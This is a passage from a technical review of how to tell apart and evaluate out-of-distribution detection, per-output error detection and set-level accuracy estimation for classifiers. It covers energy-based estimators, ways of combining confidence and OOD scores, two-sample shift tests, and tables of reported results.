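How well a method ranks errors is also a poor guide to how many there are. As Mucsányi and colleagues made the corruptions stronger, ImageNet accuracy fell from about 78% to below 25%, but the failure AUROC remained almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and AUROC fell together. For 9 of the 13 tasks in the benchmark, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. These differences are a reason for caution about results from small images alone, including Guérin and colleagues' comparison of detectors. Zhu and colleagues' main finding is better supported because they replicated it on ImageNet.

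### OOD scores as accuracy estimators

Energy does much better at accuracy estimation than at finding errors. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, use it in the same kind of regression on labelled, altered test sets as Deng and Zheng, with a statistic of the energy scores in place of the Fréchet distance. The simplest statistic is the average energy. Their own is the meta-distribution energy (MDE). With s(xᵢ) as the energy score defined earlier and a temperature of 1, it can be written as

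MDE = (1/N) Σ s(xᵢ) + log Σ exp(−s(xᵢ)),

where both sums run over the N inputs of the test set. The table gives mean absolute estimation errors in percentage points, averaged over test sets with natural shifts. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs that the classifier must label as agreeing, contradicting or neither.

| Statistic | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 8.61 | 10.90 | 16.08 |
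| ATC | 8.15 | 11.37 | 15.77 |
| Average energy | 2.88 | 3.23 | 7.23 |
| MDE | 1.78 | 2.15 | 5.76 |

Average energy had less than half the error of average confidence on all three. But the two followed accuracy about equally closely on artificially altered CIFAR-10 images, with R² values of 0.957 and 0.954 (1 would be a perfect linear relation). An energy score is not itself a measure of accuracy, so converting it into an accuracy estimate requires the labelled altered sets.

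MDE is built on per-input energy scores, but it measures their spread and discards their level, which is what an OOD detector would use. Adding the same amount to every score leaves MDE unchanged, because the first term of the formula rises by as much as the second falls. Two inputs with scores of 10 and 10 have an MDE of 0.69, as do two inputs with scores of 2 and 2, while scores of 10 and 2 give an MDE of 4.0. MDE is always zero for a single input, so it cannot rank inputs. It also grows with the size of the test set, as log N when all scores are equal, so the sets used for fitting should be about as large as the set to be evaluated.

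Statistics that do not use energy can also work well. In *MANO*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) turn each input's logits into normalized values between 0 and 1, raise these to the fourth power, average them over all inputs and classes, and take the fourth root. They prove that this number falls as the average of a certain kind of entropy rises, so it amounts to a measure of average uncertainty over the test set. They report better results than 11 competing estimators across 12 benchmarks. Xie and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both assume that the test set has the same classes as the training set, so their results do not cover new-class shift, for which OOD researchers most often use energy. Peng and colleagues also found that MDE's error grew considerably when some classes became at least five times rarer than others.

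Energy has worked less well for one measure in medical imaging. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) used MSP, entropy, energy and a score called Doctor in existing estimators, including DoC and ATC. For segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of a scan, they excluded the energy-based estimates of precision (the share of marked pixels that are right) because these were so poor. Averaging several calibrated scores worked better than using one. In the classification tests, it reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 4.9 points for the best existing method to 3.1.

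Success on one set-level task also fails to carry over to closely related ones. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) adapted methods from calibration and from quantification, which estimates what share of a test set belongs to each class. Under covariate shift, the best of the adapted calibration methods was LasCal, which was designed for label shift. The accuracy estimator LEAP did not improve with a quantification method that should suit covariate shift better.

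*Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) applies the approach of accuracy estimation to OOD detection. It predicts how well an OOD detector works on test data without labels for which inputs are OOD. It uses the overall distribution of scores to estimate how far apart the ID and OOD scores are, then predicts the detector's performance from that estimate using linear regression. Across 200 datasets, the estimated separation correlated strongly with actual performance. The output is still one number for a whole test set, and it does not identify which inputs are OOD.

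### Accuracy estimators on single inputs

Some accuracy estimators assign a value to each input, so one can test how well those values identify errors. The self-training ensembles described earlier are the clearest positive case, because Chen and colleagues measured both the accuracy estimate and the detection of individual errors.

DoC's formula subtracts the same amount from every confidence, so their order doesn't change, except for ties when values reach 0 or 1. DoC can therefore move the accuracy estimate by many points without improving on MSP's failure AUROC.

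ATC in effect gives each output a 1 if its confidence exceeds the threshold and a 0 otherwise. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, where ATC's accuracy estimate was exact, 78% of the right outputs get a 1 and 60% of the wrong ones get a 0. If these zeros and ones are used as confidence scores, their failure AUROC is only (0.78 + 0.60)/2, or 0.69.

Calibrating each class separately can change how predictions rank by confidence. Suppose a classifier is overconfident by 0.15 when it outputs "cat" and by 0.02 when it outputs "dog". A class-specific DoC lowers the confidence of a "cat" prediction from 0.90 to 0.75 and that of a "dog" prediction from 0.80 to 0.78, so the "dog" prediction now ranks higher. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues found that class-specific corrections improve accuracy estimates when some classes are much rarer than others. For ATC, the average estimation error across three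 classification tasks fell from 4.4 to 3.5 points.

They also examined their estimates at finer levels. For skin lesions, the calibrated confidences matched the accuracy within each class more closely than before. For heart and brain scans, they compared the estimated and actual segmentation quality of individual scans and found better agreement than with methods calibrated for accuracy, which overestimated the quality. But a scan contains many thousands of pixels, so an estimate for one scan is still an average over a large set. For single outputs, they only show maps in which low confidence highlights regions with errors. These examples are encouraging, but a failure AUROC over pixels would be stronger evidence.

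### Methods by task

In the table below, "tested and weak" means that a method did worse than MSP in most comparisons, or worse than ATC for accuracy estimation. "Not tested" means that none of the studies named so far measured that combination. Most of the untested combinations involve accuracy estimators, and some are untested because the method needs a whole set of inputs, as MDE, the Fréchet distance and agreement lines do.

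| Method | Finding wrong outputs | Detecting OOD inputs | Estimating accuracy on a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (averaged for a set) | tested | tested | tested and weak |
| Temperature scaling | tested | tested | tested and weak |
| Focal loss, label smoothing | tested and weak | not tested | not tested |
| Energy | tested and weak | tested | tested |
| MaxLogit | tested and weak | tested | not tested |
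| ODIN | tested and weak | tested | not tested |
| Mahalanobis score | tested and weak | tested | not tested |
| Outlier exposure | tested and weak | tested | not tested |
| Mutual information (epistemic part) | tested and weak | tested | not tested |
| Self-training ensembles | tested | not tested | tested |
| Fréchet distance | not tested | not tested | tested and weak |
| DoC | not tested | not tested | tested and weak |
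| ATC | not tested | not tested | tested |
| Agreement-on-the-line | not tested | not tested | tested |
| MDE | not tested | not tested | tested |

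## Whether to reject errors and unfamiliar inputs with one score or two

A deployed classifier may need to reject both its own mistakes and inputs it was never meant to handle, but researchers have found no score that is reliably best at both. They disagree about what to do. Some argue that only errors matter, so OOD detection needs no separate test. Others propose merging a confidence score and an OOD score into one number. A third group keeps the two scores separate and gives each its own threshold.

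### Judging every rejection by whether the output is wrong

The stated purpose of most papers on OOD detection for classifiers is to prevent wrong outputs. Jaeger and colleagues object that these papers instead test whether a detector can separate two datasets. In such a test, a detector scores better for accepting a familiar input, even if the classifier gets it wrong. Jaeger and colleagues ask researchers to score detectors by how well each identifies the classifier's errors whenever there is a classifier whose errors matter.

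Guérin and colleagues add that a stand-in task makes sense only when the real one is hard to measure. Researchers can easily measure errors by running the classifier on labelled test sets, but deciding where the training distribution ends is much harder. The change would not require new methods, since developers build OOD detectors and error detectors in the same way and only evaluate them differently.

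The case is strongest under new-class shift, where a test that counts errors already includes every OOD input, as well as the errors on familiar inputs that an OOD test leaves out.

Error counts are harder to interpret when a classifier can be right by luck. The classifier in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* sorts brain recordings into normal and abnormal. Its accuracy was 80.5% on familiar recordings and 67.5% on an equal mix of these and versions with the wrong sampling rate, so it was right on about 54.5% of the altered recordings, little better than a coin toss. A detector that rejects all the altered recordings appears to discard many good outputs, although no doctor should rely on those outputs. A confidence score that matched the true chance of being right would avoid this problem, because it would be about 0.55 for these recordings and any cautious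 threshold would reject them.

A more basic reply is that some users care about where an input comes from. Jaeger and colleagues accept this for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and no labels, and so no errors to count. But it can also matter when there is a classifier. Suppose a biologist runs a beetle classifier on thousands of photographs to look for undescribed species. A known beetle with the wrong label is an error, but finding it doesn't help the biologist. Similarly, someone collecting new training data may gain more from photographs of a kind the training set lacks than from another blurred picture of a common beetle.

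If a regulator has approved a scan-reading system for adults only, a child's scan is outside the approved range even if the system reads it correctly. But checking the patient's date of birth would identify such scans better than any score.

If a system exists only to give right answers, it is better judged by how well it rejects errors than by how well it rejects unfamiliar inputs. It could still use an OOD score, which may catch errors that a confidence score misses.

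### Combining the signals into one score

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, study a system that should accept only correct outputs on in-distribution (ID) inputs. It must reject both errors on ID inputs and inputs from new classes, but it doesn't need to tell them apart. The user decides how much worse it is to accept one kind than the other.

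Giving higher scores to errors on familiar inputs can improve OOD AUROC, because those inputs count as ID, but it hurts the combined goal by making those errors harder to reject. Xia and Bouganis observed this with energy, using a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes and iNaturalist photographs as the OOD inputs. Energy detected OOD inputs better than MSP, mainly because it scored the classifier's errors more like its correct outputs.

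Their own method, SIRC, starts from MSP and lowers the confidence of inputs for which a second score is unusually low. With their default settings, the combined score is

−(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−(z + 3))),

where z is how many standard deviations the second score lies above its average on ID data. Developers can compute it without any OOD examples. One choice for the second score is the Residual, which measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. A minus sign makes unusual inputs score low.

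For a typical input, z is 0 and the second factor is 1.05, so the score is almost the same as with MSP alone. The factor rises to 2 at z = −3 and 8.4 at z = −5. An input with an MSP of 0.95 and a z of −5 therefore gets the same score as a typical input with an MSP of 0.60.

The table shows the share of unwanted inputs that each score let through when the threshold kept 95% of the correct outputs. ViM adds the Residual score to the energy score.

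| Score | Familiar errors | OOD inputs, average of nine datasets | Similar ImageNet classes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.2% | 59.7% | 56.8% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% | 29.1% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 80.3% | 0.3% |
| SIRC (MSP and Residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 11.0% |

SIRC accepted no more errors on familiar inputs than MSP did, and it accepted fewer OOD inputs on average. However, more than half of that improvement came from the images of random noise. Without them, MSP accepted an average of 41.6% of OOD inputs and SIRC accepted 38.0%. SIRC did not help on the new classes most similar to the known ones.

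The best score also depends on the conditions in which the system will be used. In Xia and Bouganis' tests, MSP was best when errors on familiar inputs made up most of the total loss. Other scores outperformed MSP as OOD inputs became more common or accepting them was penalized more heavily, but energy and ViM never did so on the OOD datasets closest to ImageNet.

Narasimhan and colleagues derive a combination from the costs. Let c_in be the cost of rejecting an ID input, c_out the cost of accepting an OOD one, and 1 − c_in − c_out the cost of accepting a wrong output on an ID input. The best policy is to reject x if

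(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max P(y|x)) + c_out · p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID) > c_in.

The first term is the weighted chance of an error, and the second is the weighted density ratio, here with the OOD density in the numerator. If accepting OOD inputs carries no penalty, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. If errors on ID inputs carry no penalty, only the density ratio remains.

The earlier example with two bell curves and a flat OOD background shows how the sum works. Suppose accepting an error has a loss of 0.6 and each of the other two mistakes has a loss of 0.2.

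| x | Chance of error | OOD density / ID density | Weighted sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.49 | reject |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.21 | reject |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.05 | accept |
| 8 | almost 0 | 16 million | 3 million | reject |

The rule rejects both the ambiguous input at x = 0 and the remote one at x = 8, whereas Chow's rule and the density-ratio rule each accept one of them. It also rejects x = 0.5, where neither term alone exceeds the limit of 0.2.

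SIRC multiplies its two parts instead of adding them, so it can fail to reject an unfamiliar input when the classifier is nearly certain. An input with an MSP of 0.9999 and a z of −5 still ranks above a typical input with an MSP of 0.999. With a sum, a large enough density ratio leads to rejection however confident the classifier is.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, consider a slightly different goal, in which the system must accept at least a set share of ID inputs. They too prove that the best score is a weighted sum of the chance of error and the density ratio. SIRC is therefore not optimal even when both scores it combines are perfect, but they confirm that it works very well in practice.

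The sum depends on the density ratio, which is unknown. Narasimhan and colleagues replace it with an existing OOD score, such as the Residual, which may be on the wrong scale. They tested the sum on ImageNet with eight OOD datasets, counting an accepted OOD input as three times as bad as an accepted error. With the Residual, the sum did better than MSP and SIRC on five datasets and worse than MSP on the other three. With a different OOD score, the total of the absolute feature values, it did worse than MSP on all eight. SIRC with the Residual had smaller gains, but it beat MSP on seven datasets and nearly matched it on the eighth.

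Narasimhan and colleagues also offer a version that estimates the ratio from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, which developers could record while the system is in use. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, this version performed best on five of seven OOD datasets when the mixture contained the same kind of OOD input as the test. When the kinds differed, it performed best in only three of ten comparisons.

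Some outside information of this sort is necessary. Franc and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from ID data, however much it has, can guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every possible OOD distribution. In the bell-curve example, replacing the flat background with a third class in the middle meant that x = 8 should be accepted, although the ID data stayed the same. SIRC can still work well, but only when its second score happens to suit the OOD inputs it receives.

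### Keeping two scores with two thresholds

With two separate scores, developers can use the best method from each field, and an operator can see why the system rejected an input, which may determine what to do next. For example, an ambiguous brain recording should go to a specialist, whereas an unfamiliar one may mean that a technician should check the equipment.

The study of brain recordings used such a system. Its OOD score, SITN, comes from a generative model that turns each recording into noise. SITN is high when the result doesn't resemble the noise used in the model's training. The researchers set the SITN threshold to reject about 1% of familiar recordings. They also converted MSP into a calibrated probability that an output was right, and rejected outputs for which it was below 60%. They set both thresholds using only familiar validation data.

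MSP alone raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% on familiar recordings, but only from 67.5% to 69.3% on the mix of familiar and altered recordings. It accepted a slightly larger share of the altered recordings (about 90%) than of the familiar ones (88%). With both scores, accuracy was 84.1% on the familiar recordings and on the mix. Adding the second score only slightly reduced the share of familiar recordings accepted, from 88% to 86.9%.

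These results are for an alteration that SITN detects almost perfectly, with an OOD AUROC of 0.989. For a mild filter that removes some of the slowest brain waves, its AUROC was only 0.604, so it would accept many of the filtered recordings. That is harmless if the classifier still classifies them correctly, which is a reason to measure accuracy as well as detection.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (March 2026) turns the two-score system into a general way of comparing methods. The system accepts an output only if

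s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID,

where s_OOD is an OOD score, s_ID is a confidence score, and the two values of τ are their thresholds. An acceptance is right only if the input is ID and the output is correct. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that meet this condition, and recall is the number of right acceptances divided by the number of all ID inputs. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

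Suppose a test has 100 ID inputs, of which the classifier labels 80 correctly, and 50 inputs from new classes.

| | No rejection | Confidence threshold only | Both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ID outputs accepted | 80 | 72 | 68 |
| Wrong ID outputs accepted | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| New-class inputs accepted | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Precision | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 72% | 68% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

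The second threshold rejects four correct outputs but also 20 new-class inputs, so F1 rises. Recall cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy, which is 80% here, because the 20 wrong outputs remain in recall's denominator even if the system rejects them all.

DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC adapts AURC to pairs of thresholds. Coverage becomes the share of ID inputs accepted, and risk becomes the share of accepted inputs that are OOD or have a wrong prediction. The last column of the example has a coverage of 75% and a risk of 20%. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC takes the lowest risk at each coverage and averages those risks.

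The next table gives results on OpenOOD datasets for MSP alone and for MSP with the second score that did best in each column. F1 is in percent, AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and the two-score rows use DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

| | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, MSP alone | 67.42 | 57.03 | 70.55 | 79.05 |
| F1, two scores | 67.67 | 59.16 | 70.70 | 79.60 |
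| AURC, MSP alone | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| AURC, two scores | 196 | 313 | 226 | 77 |

The second score lowered AURC by 15% and 21% on far-OOD inputs, but by only 3% and 6% on near-OOD inputs, where the best F1 barely changed. An extra OOD score therefore helps least with inputs that resemble the known classes, which was also true of SIRC.

A score that performs poorly alone can still be useful as a second score. On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, the best second score was Gram, which checks for unusual correlations among a network's internal activations. Used alone, Gram had the worst AURC of all the methods compared, at 549. It probably adds information that MSP lacks.

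Franc and colleagues' result implies that two separate thresholds are not the best possible rule either. In the bell-curve example, limits of 1/3 on the chance of error and 1 on the density ratio would accept x = 0.5, which the weighted sum rejects. Lowering the first limit to 0.1 would reject x = 0.5, but it would also reject an input with the same chance of error and a density ratio of only 0.25, which the sum accepts. This argument assumes that developers know both quantities. With real scores they don't, and a badly scaled sum may do worse than two sensible thresholds.

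### How the choice of thresholds affects the comparison

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* proves that DS-F1 is never lower than the F1 of one score, and that DS-AURC is never higher than the corresponding AURC. This is because the best pair of thresholds can't do worse than a pair whose second threshold is so low that it rejects nothing, which gives the same result as using the first score alone. The guarantee would hold even if the second score were a random number, so it isn't evidence that a second score is useful.

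The guarantee also depends on choosing thresholds with the test labels, including the labels for which inputs are OOD. A deployed system has no such labels. Choosing thresholds this way also favors the pair of scores in the comparison with SIRC, because a single score has only one threshold for each coverage, while a pair has many possible combinations. The study also used OOD validation examples to tune the settings of the OOD scores.

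One reported result contradicts the guarantee. The acceptance rule treats the two scores alike, so swapping their roles should not change the best F1. With ViM as the OOD score and MSP as the confidence score, DS-F1 on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 was 67.5%. With the roles swapped, it was 47.3%, below the 67.4% of MSP alone. The search for the best thresholds probably missed useful values for ViM, so this result is weak evidence that ViM is a bad confidence score.

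Only one experiment in the study chose the thresholds in advance. It used a CIFAR-100 classifier, with MSP as the confidence score and ReAct as the OOD score. It set the thresholds on validation images, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, and tested them with handwritten digits as the OOD inputs. The table gives test F1 in percent.

| Thresholds chosen on | MSP only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
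| Validation images and CIFAR-10 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| The test images and digits themselves | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

The two scores together still did best, by 1.1 points. This result is more informative than the guarantee. But choosing the thresholds with the wrong kind of OOD input lowered the pair's performance by 5.9 points, and ReAct alone with ideal thresholds beat the pair with realistic ones. The best MSP threshold for the pair was 0.93 on the validation data and 0.37 on the test data. The experiment used only one classifier and one change of OOD dataset, so it can't show how large these effects usually are.

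Developers who don't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can set both thresholds using familiar data, as in the study of brain recordings. They can then estimate how many familiar inputs the system will reject, but not how many unfamiliar ones it will catch.

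## How to tell which task a paper or a deployment is about

Papers on the three tasks use many of the same terms and scores, so a title or abstract may not show which task a paper addresses. Four questions are usually enough to identify the task.

1. Does the method return one number for a whole set of inputs, or one for each input? One number for the set cannot tell a user which outputs to discard. Only the final result counts here, because many accuracy estimators score every input along the way.
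2. Do the researchers check the result against true accuracy, the correctness of each output, or the origin of each input? A good result is evidence only about the thing they checked. The description of the metric normally gives the answer, since anyone who computes an AUROC has to define the two groups that the score should separate.
3. If a different model replaced this one, would the right answers change? A new model has a different accuracy and makes different errors, but it doesn't change where an input came from. An OOD detector's scores may still change, because they often depend on the model's features.
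4. If the other inputs in the batch changed, could the output for this one change? If so, the method needs a batch and can't judge a single input as it arrives.

The table gives the usual answers, including those for two kinds of test that judge whether a whole batch has shifted.

| Task | Result | Checked against | Do the right answers depend on the model? | Does the result depend on the other inputs? |
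|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy estimation | One number for a set | True accuracy | yes | yes |
| Uncertainty estimation | A score for each output | Whether the output is correct | yes | usually no |
| OOD detection | A score for each input | Whether the input comes from the training distribution | no | usually no |
| Test for any shift | One verdict for a set | Whether the distribution has changed | no | yes |
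| Test for harmful shift | One verdict for a set | Whether the model has become less accurate | yes | yes |

Chen and colleagues' self-training ensembles are one exception to "usually no". They learn from the whole test set before marking individual errors, so they may mark the same input differently in different batches.

A score's formula does not show which task the score is used for. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study monitors for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They note that OOD detectors and error monitors often use the same techniques and differ mainly in their objective and evaluation.

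Much of an OOD detector's AUROC may also come from detecting classification errors. To check for this, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares OOD inputs separately with the familiar inputs that the model classifies correctly and with those it misclassifies. Score B in the earlier batch of ten had an OOD AUROC of 0.875. Split this way, its AUROC is 1 for the correctly classified inputs and 0.5 (chance level) for the misclassified ones, so it separates right outputs from wrong ones but does not distinguish a new class from an ordinary mistake.

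### Five papers whose wording can mislead

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* is about accuracy estimation, though its title could suggest OOD detection. Garg and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to describe the whole test set and "performance" to mean accuracy. They compare ATC's single estimate for the set with the true accuracy, and they describe OOD detection as a separate field.

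*AP-OOD*, from February 2026, presents OOD detection as a way to prevent erroneous outputs and hallucination. One of its examples is a summariser trained on BBC articles that responds to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". In the main experiments, however, the detector must distinguish articles in XSUM, the summariser's training collection, from texts in four other collections. For CNN/DM, a collection of news articles, the AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.69 for the Mahalanobis score. The detector gets the same credit for flagging an article whether the summary is good or just a copyright notice, so the AUROC doesn't show how many bad summaries the detector would catch.

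How much this matters depends on the OOD data. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) aims to stop a model from confidently marking lung tumours in the wrong places. It also scores its detector on origin, but its OOD scans come from healthy people or from patients with other conditions, such as pulmonary embolism or kidney cancer. If the model marks a lung tumour on such a scan, it is usually wrong, so rejecting the scan also removes the error. The detector's AUROCs of more than 0.93 are therefore reasonable evidence that it can catch errors of this kind, but not that it can catch poor outlines of real lung tumours.

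*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* is misleading in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues use OOD scores, but only to find a language model's wrong answers, which is failure detection. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, their best score had an AUROC of 0.69 with a small Llama model, compared with 0.63 for a score based on the average log-probability per token. The best score measures how far the model's features are from the point where it would predict a different token, calculated as the gap between two logits divided by the distance between the corresponding weight vectors. Like MSP, it depends on how close the alternatives are, which may be why it can find errors.

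Most of the results in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (Meleti and Nirschl, 2026) are OOD AUROCs with MSP as the score, although "uncertainty-aware" suggests a test of whether confidence matches correctness. The paper also reports calibration on familiar images. Meleti and Nirschl trained a classifier on one collection of stained brain tissue and treated another collection, with the same class labels, as OOD. The AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing, which they suggest is because the collections share a task and labels. If the classifier is equally accurate on both collections, a user should want similar confidence on both. But the paper reports accuracy only for the familiar collection, so the low AUROC could reflect either appropriate confidence or overconfidence.

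*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses "failures" to mean deterioration in a model's performance on new data, not single wrong outputs. Its method tests for this deterioration and returns one result for a batch.

### Testing whether a whole batch has shifted

A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. The user measures the difference between the sets and raises an alarm if a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists several such tests, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of values below each level in the two sets and takes the largest gap.

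Suppose 30% of a classifier's training photographs and 45% of the new ones fall below a certain brightness, a gap of 0.15, and no other brightness level gives a larger gap. With 1,000 photographs in each set and no shift, the largest gap would exceed 0.061 by chance only 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With 100 photographs in each set, the limit is 0.19 and the same gap raises no alarm. With 10,000 in each, a gap of 0.02 is enough to raise one. The alarm depends on the size of the shift and the amount of data, but not on the model.

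A detected shift does not always lower accuracy. The classifier in an earlier example was right on 90% of daylight photographs and 50% of night ones. If the share of daylight photographs rises from 75% to 90%, a large enough batch will trigger the alarm, but accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. If a spam filter's users decide they no longer want newsletters, the same emails keep arriving, but some of the right labels have changed, which no test that examines only the emails can detect.

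*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* reports that engineers use measures of data drift as proxies for performance loss, even though the two are only weakly correlated. A failed database operation that empties a group of columns may hardly affect a model's performance, while slightly outdated values in another column may seriously reduce it.

Batch tests and OOD detectors can also give different results. A batch with more night photographs than usual has shifted, even if none of them is OOD. One airplane among 10,000 photographs of pets is OOD, but a test on the whole batch would almost certainly miss it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "OOD detection" for both testing batches for shift and flagging individual inputs.

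Some newer tests try to raise an alarm only when a shift does harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the model's average loss since deployment and checks whether it has risen too far above the loss on pre-deployment data. *Suitability Filter* (2025) resembles uncertainty estimation because it starts from signals for single inputs, but it combines them into one decision about the whole dataset.

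*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that detects harmful shifts in the data given to prior-fitted networks, which read a table of labelled rows as part of their input and classify new rows without further training. The test briefly retrains the last part of the network to change its earlier predictions on a new batch while still classifying a small labelled set of familiar rows correctly. If the new batch is also familiar, these aims conflict, and the loss on the labelled rows stays high. Under a harmful shift they conflict less, and the loss falls further. The test repeats this procedure on batches known to be familiar, and raises an alarm if the loss for the new batch would be among the lowest 5% of their losses.

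With 99 familiar batches, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% + 1/100, or 6%. This guarantee covers only batches with no shift. For harmless shifts, the evidence is experimental. Across 14 datasets, the test had the best balance between catching harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for these results using data they knew to be shifted, so the guarantee does not cover the results, and a user without such data may do worse.

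### Anomaly detection, operating conditions and robustness

Anomaly detection looks for data points that differ greatly from the rest. As Li and colleagues point out, such points may just be rare in the training distribution, so an anomaly doesn't imply a shift. A bank that searches last year's payments for unusual ones is doing anomaly detection, and it may have no separate training data. Some OOD detection papers define their task similarly, so the boundary between the two tasks is not always clear. *AP-OOD* counts an input as OOD if its probability density under the training distribution is below a threshold. Under that definition, a photograph of a very rare breed of dog could be OOD even if the training photographs included that breed.

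"ODD" stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers intend a system to work, though it can look like a misprint for "OOD". For an aircraft, these conditions might include the weather and the time of day. Dario and colleagues treat checks on them as a third kind of monitoring. The right answers come from a written specification, so changing the model or its training data would not change them. Dario and colleagues also use "OOD" more narrowly than most researchers do, for inputs that meet the specification but lie outside the training distribution.

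Research on robustness, domain adaptation or "OOD generalisation" tries to make models more accurate under shift. It produces a better model rather than a score or an estimate, and researchers measure its success by accuracy on labelled test data. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish preventing errors from detecting the ones that remain. Adaptation does not remove the need for detection. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a prior-fitted network designed for data that change over time, every harmful shift remained harmful, and the adapted network did measurably worse on three datasets.

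### Words with several meanings

| Term | Meanings in use |
|---|---|
| Confidence | The maximum softmax probability; a calibrated probability that an output is right; any score that ranks outputs, including an OOD score; the reliability of a statistical estimate, as in "confidence interval" |
| Uncertainty | Doubt about the right label; doubt about the right model; a score that developers use to detect OOD inputs; the likely error of an accuracy estimate |
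| Failure, failure prediction | A wrong output; a fall in accuracy over a batch; a robot not completing its task |
| OOD | From a new class; from outside the training distribution in any way; from outside it but within the specified operating conditions; a whole test set from another source, as in "OOD performance" |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency; the use of familiar data to set an alarm threshold |

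*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses "failure" in the robotic sense and also borrows OOD scores. It fits one score to successful runs and another to failed ones, then uses the difference to predict whether the current run will fail. The predictions are checked against whether the robot completes its task, not whether the situation is new.

A claim of better "uncertainty" can rest on either of two tests. *probly* (2026) describes both OOD detection and selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, as standard tests of uncertainty methods. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, deep ensembles and several other methods clearly outperformed a single network at detecting far-OOD images, but the single network was much more competitive at selective prediction.

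### Which metric suits which need

| Need | Task | Metric that shows whether a method serves it | Metric that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to release or retrain a model | Accuracy estimation | Mean absolute estimation error on test sets with similar shifts | Failure AUROC |
| Sending single cases to a person | Uncertainty estimation | Error rate among accepted outputs when people review as many cases as they have time for | Expected calibration error |
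| Finding new classes | OOD detection | OOD AUROC on new classes like those expected in use | Failure AUROC on familiar inputs |
| Choosing the most accurate of several models without labels | Accuracy estimation for each model | Accuracy lost by picking the model with the highest estimate | Mean absolute estimation error |

For a release decision, the acceptable estimation error depends on how close the model is to the required accuracy. An error of three points is harmless if the estimate is 20 points above the requirement, but not if it is one point above. A failure AUROC doesn't help with this decision, because it may barely change while accuracy collapses, as it did in Mucsányi and colleagues' tests on corrupted images. Even a perfect accuracy estimate doesn't show whether to retrain the model. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, a change in the population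 may call for retraining, but a fault in the data pipeline calls for a repair.

When people can review only a tenth of all cases, the relevant measure is the error rate among the other nine tenths. To compare confidence scores without fixing that share, researchers often use AURC or E-AURC. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, use E-AURC because their five image classifiers differ in accuracy. They report that feature-based OOD detectors consistently do worse than MSP at this task. Their own method also uses feature distances, but it first removes the main directions of variation and then measures distances only to correctly classified training examples of the predicted class. Combined with MSP, it matched or improved on MSP alone in 382 of 385 tests under shift. The gains were smallest where MSP already ranked outputs well.

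When the task is to find new classes, the choice of OOD data matters as much as the metric. Hofman and colleagues warn that an OOD AUROC depends on the kind of shift in the test data as well as on the quality of the score. A biologist who expects to encounter new beetle species learns little from a detector's AUROC on photographs of house numbers.

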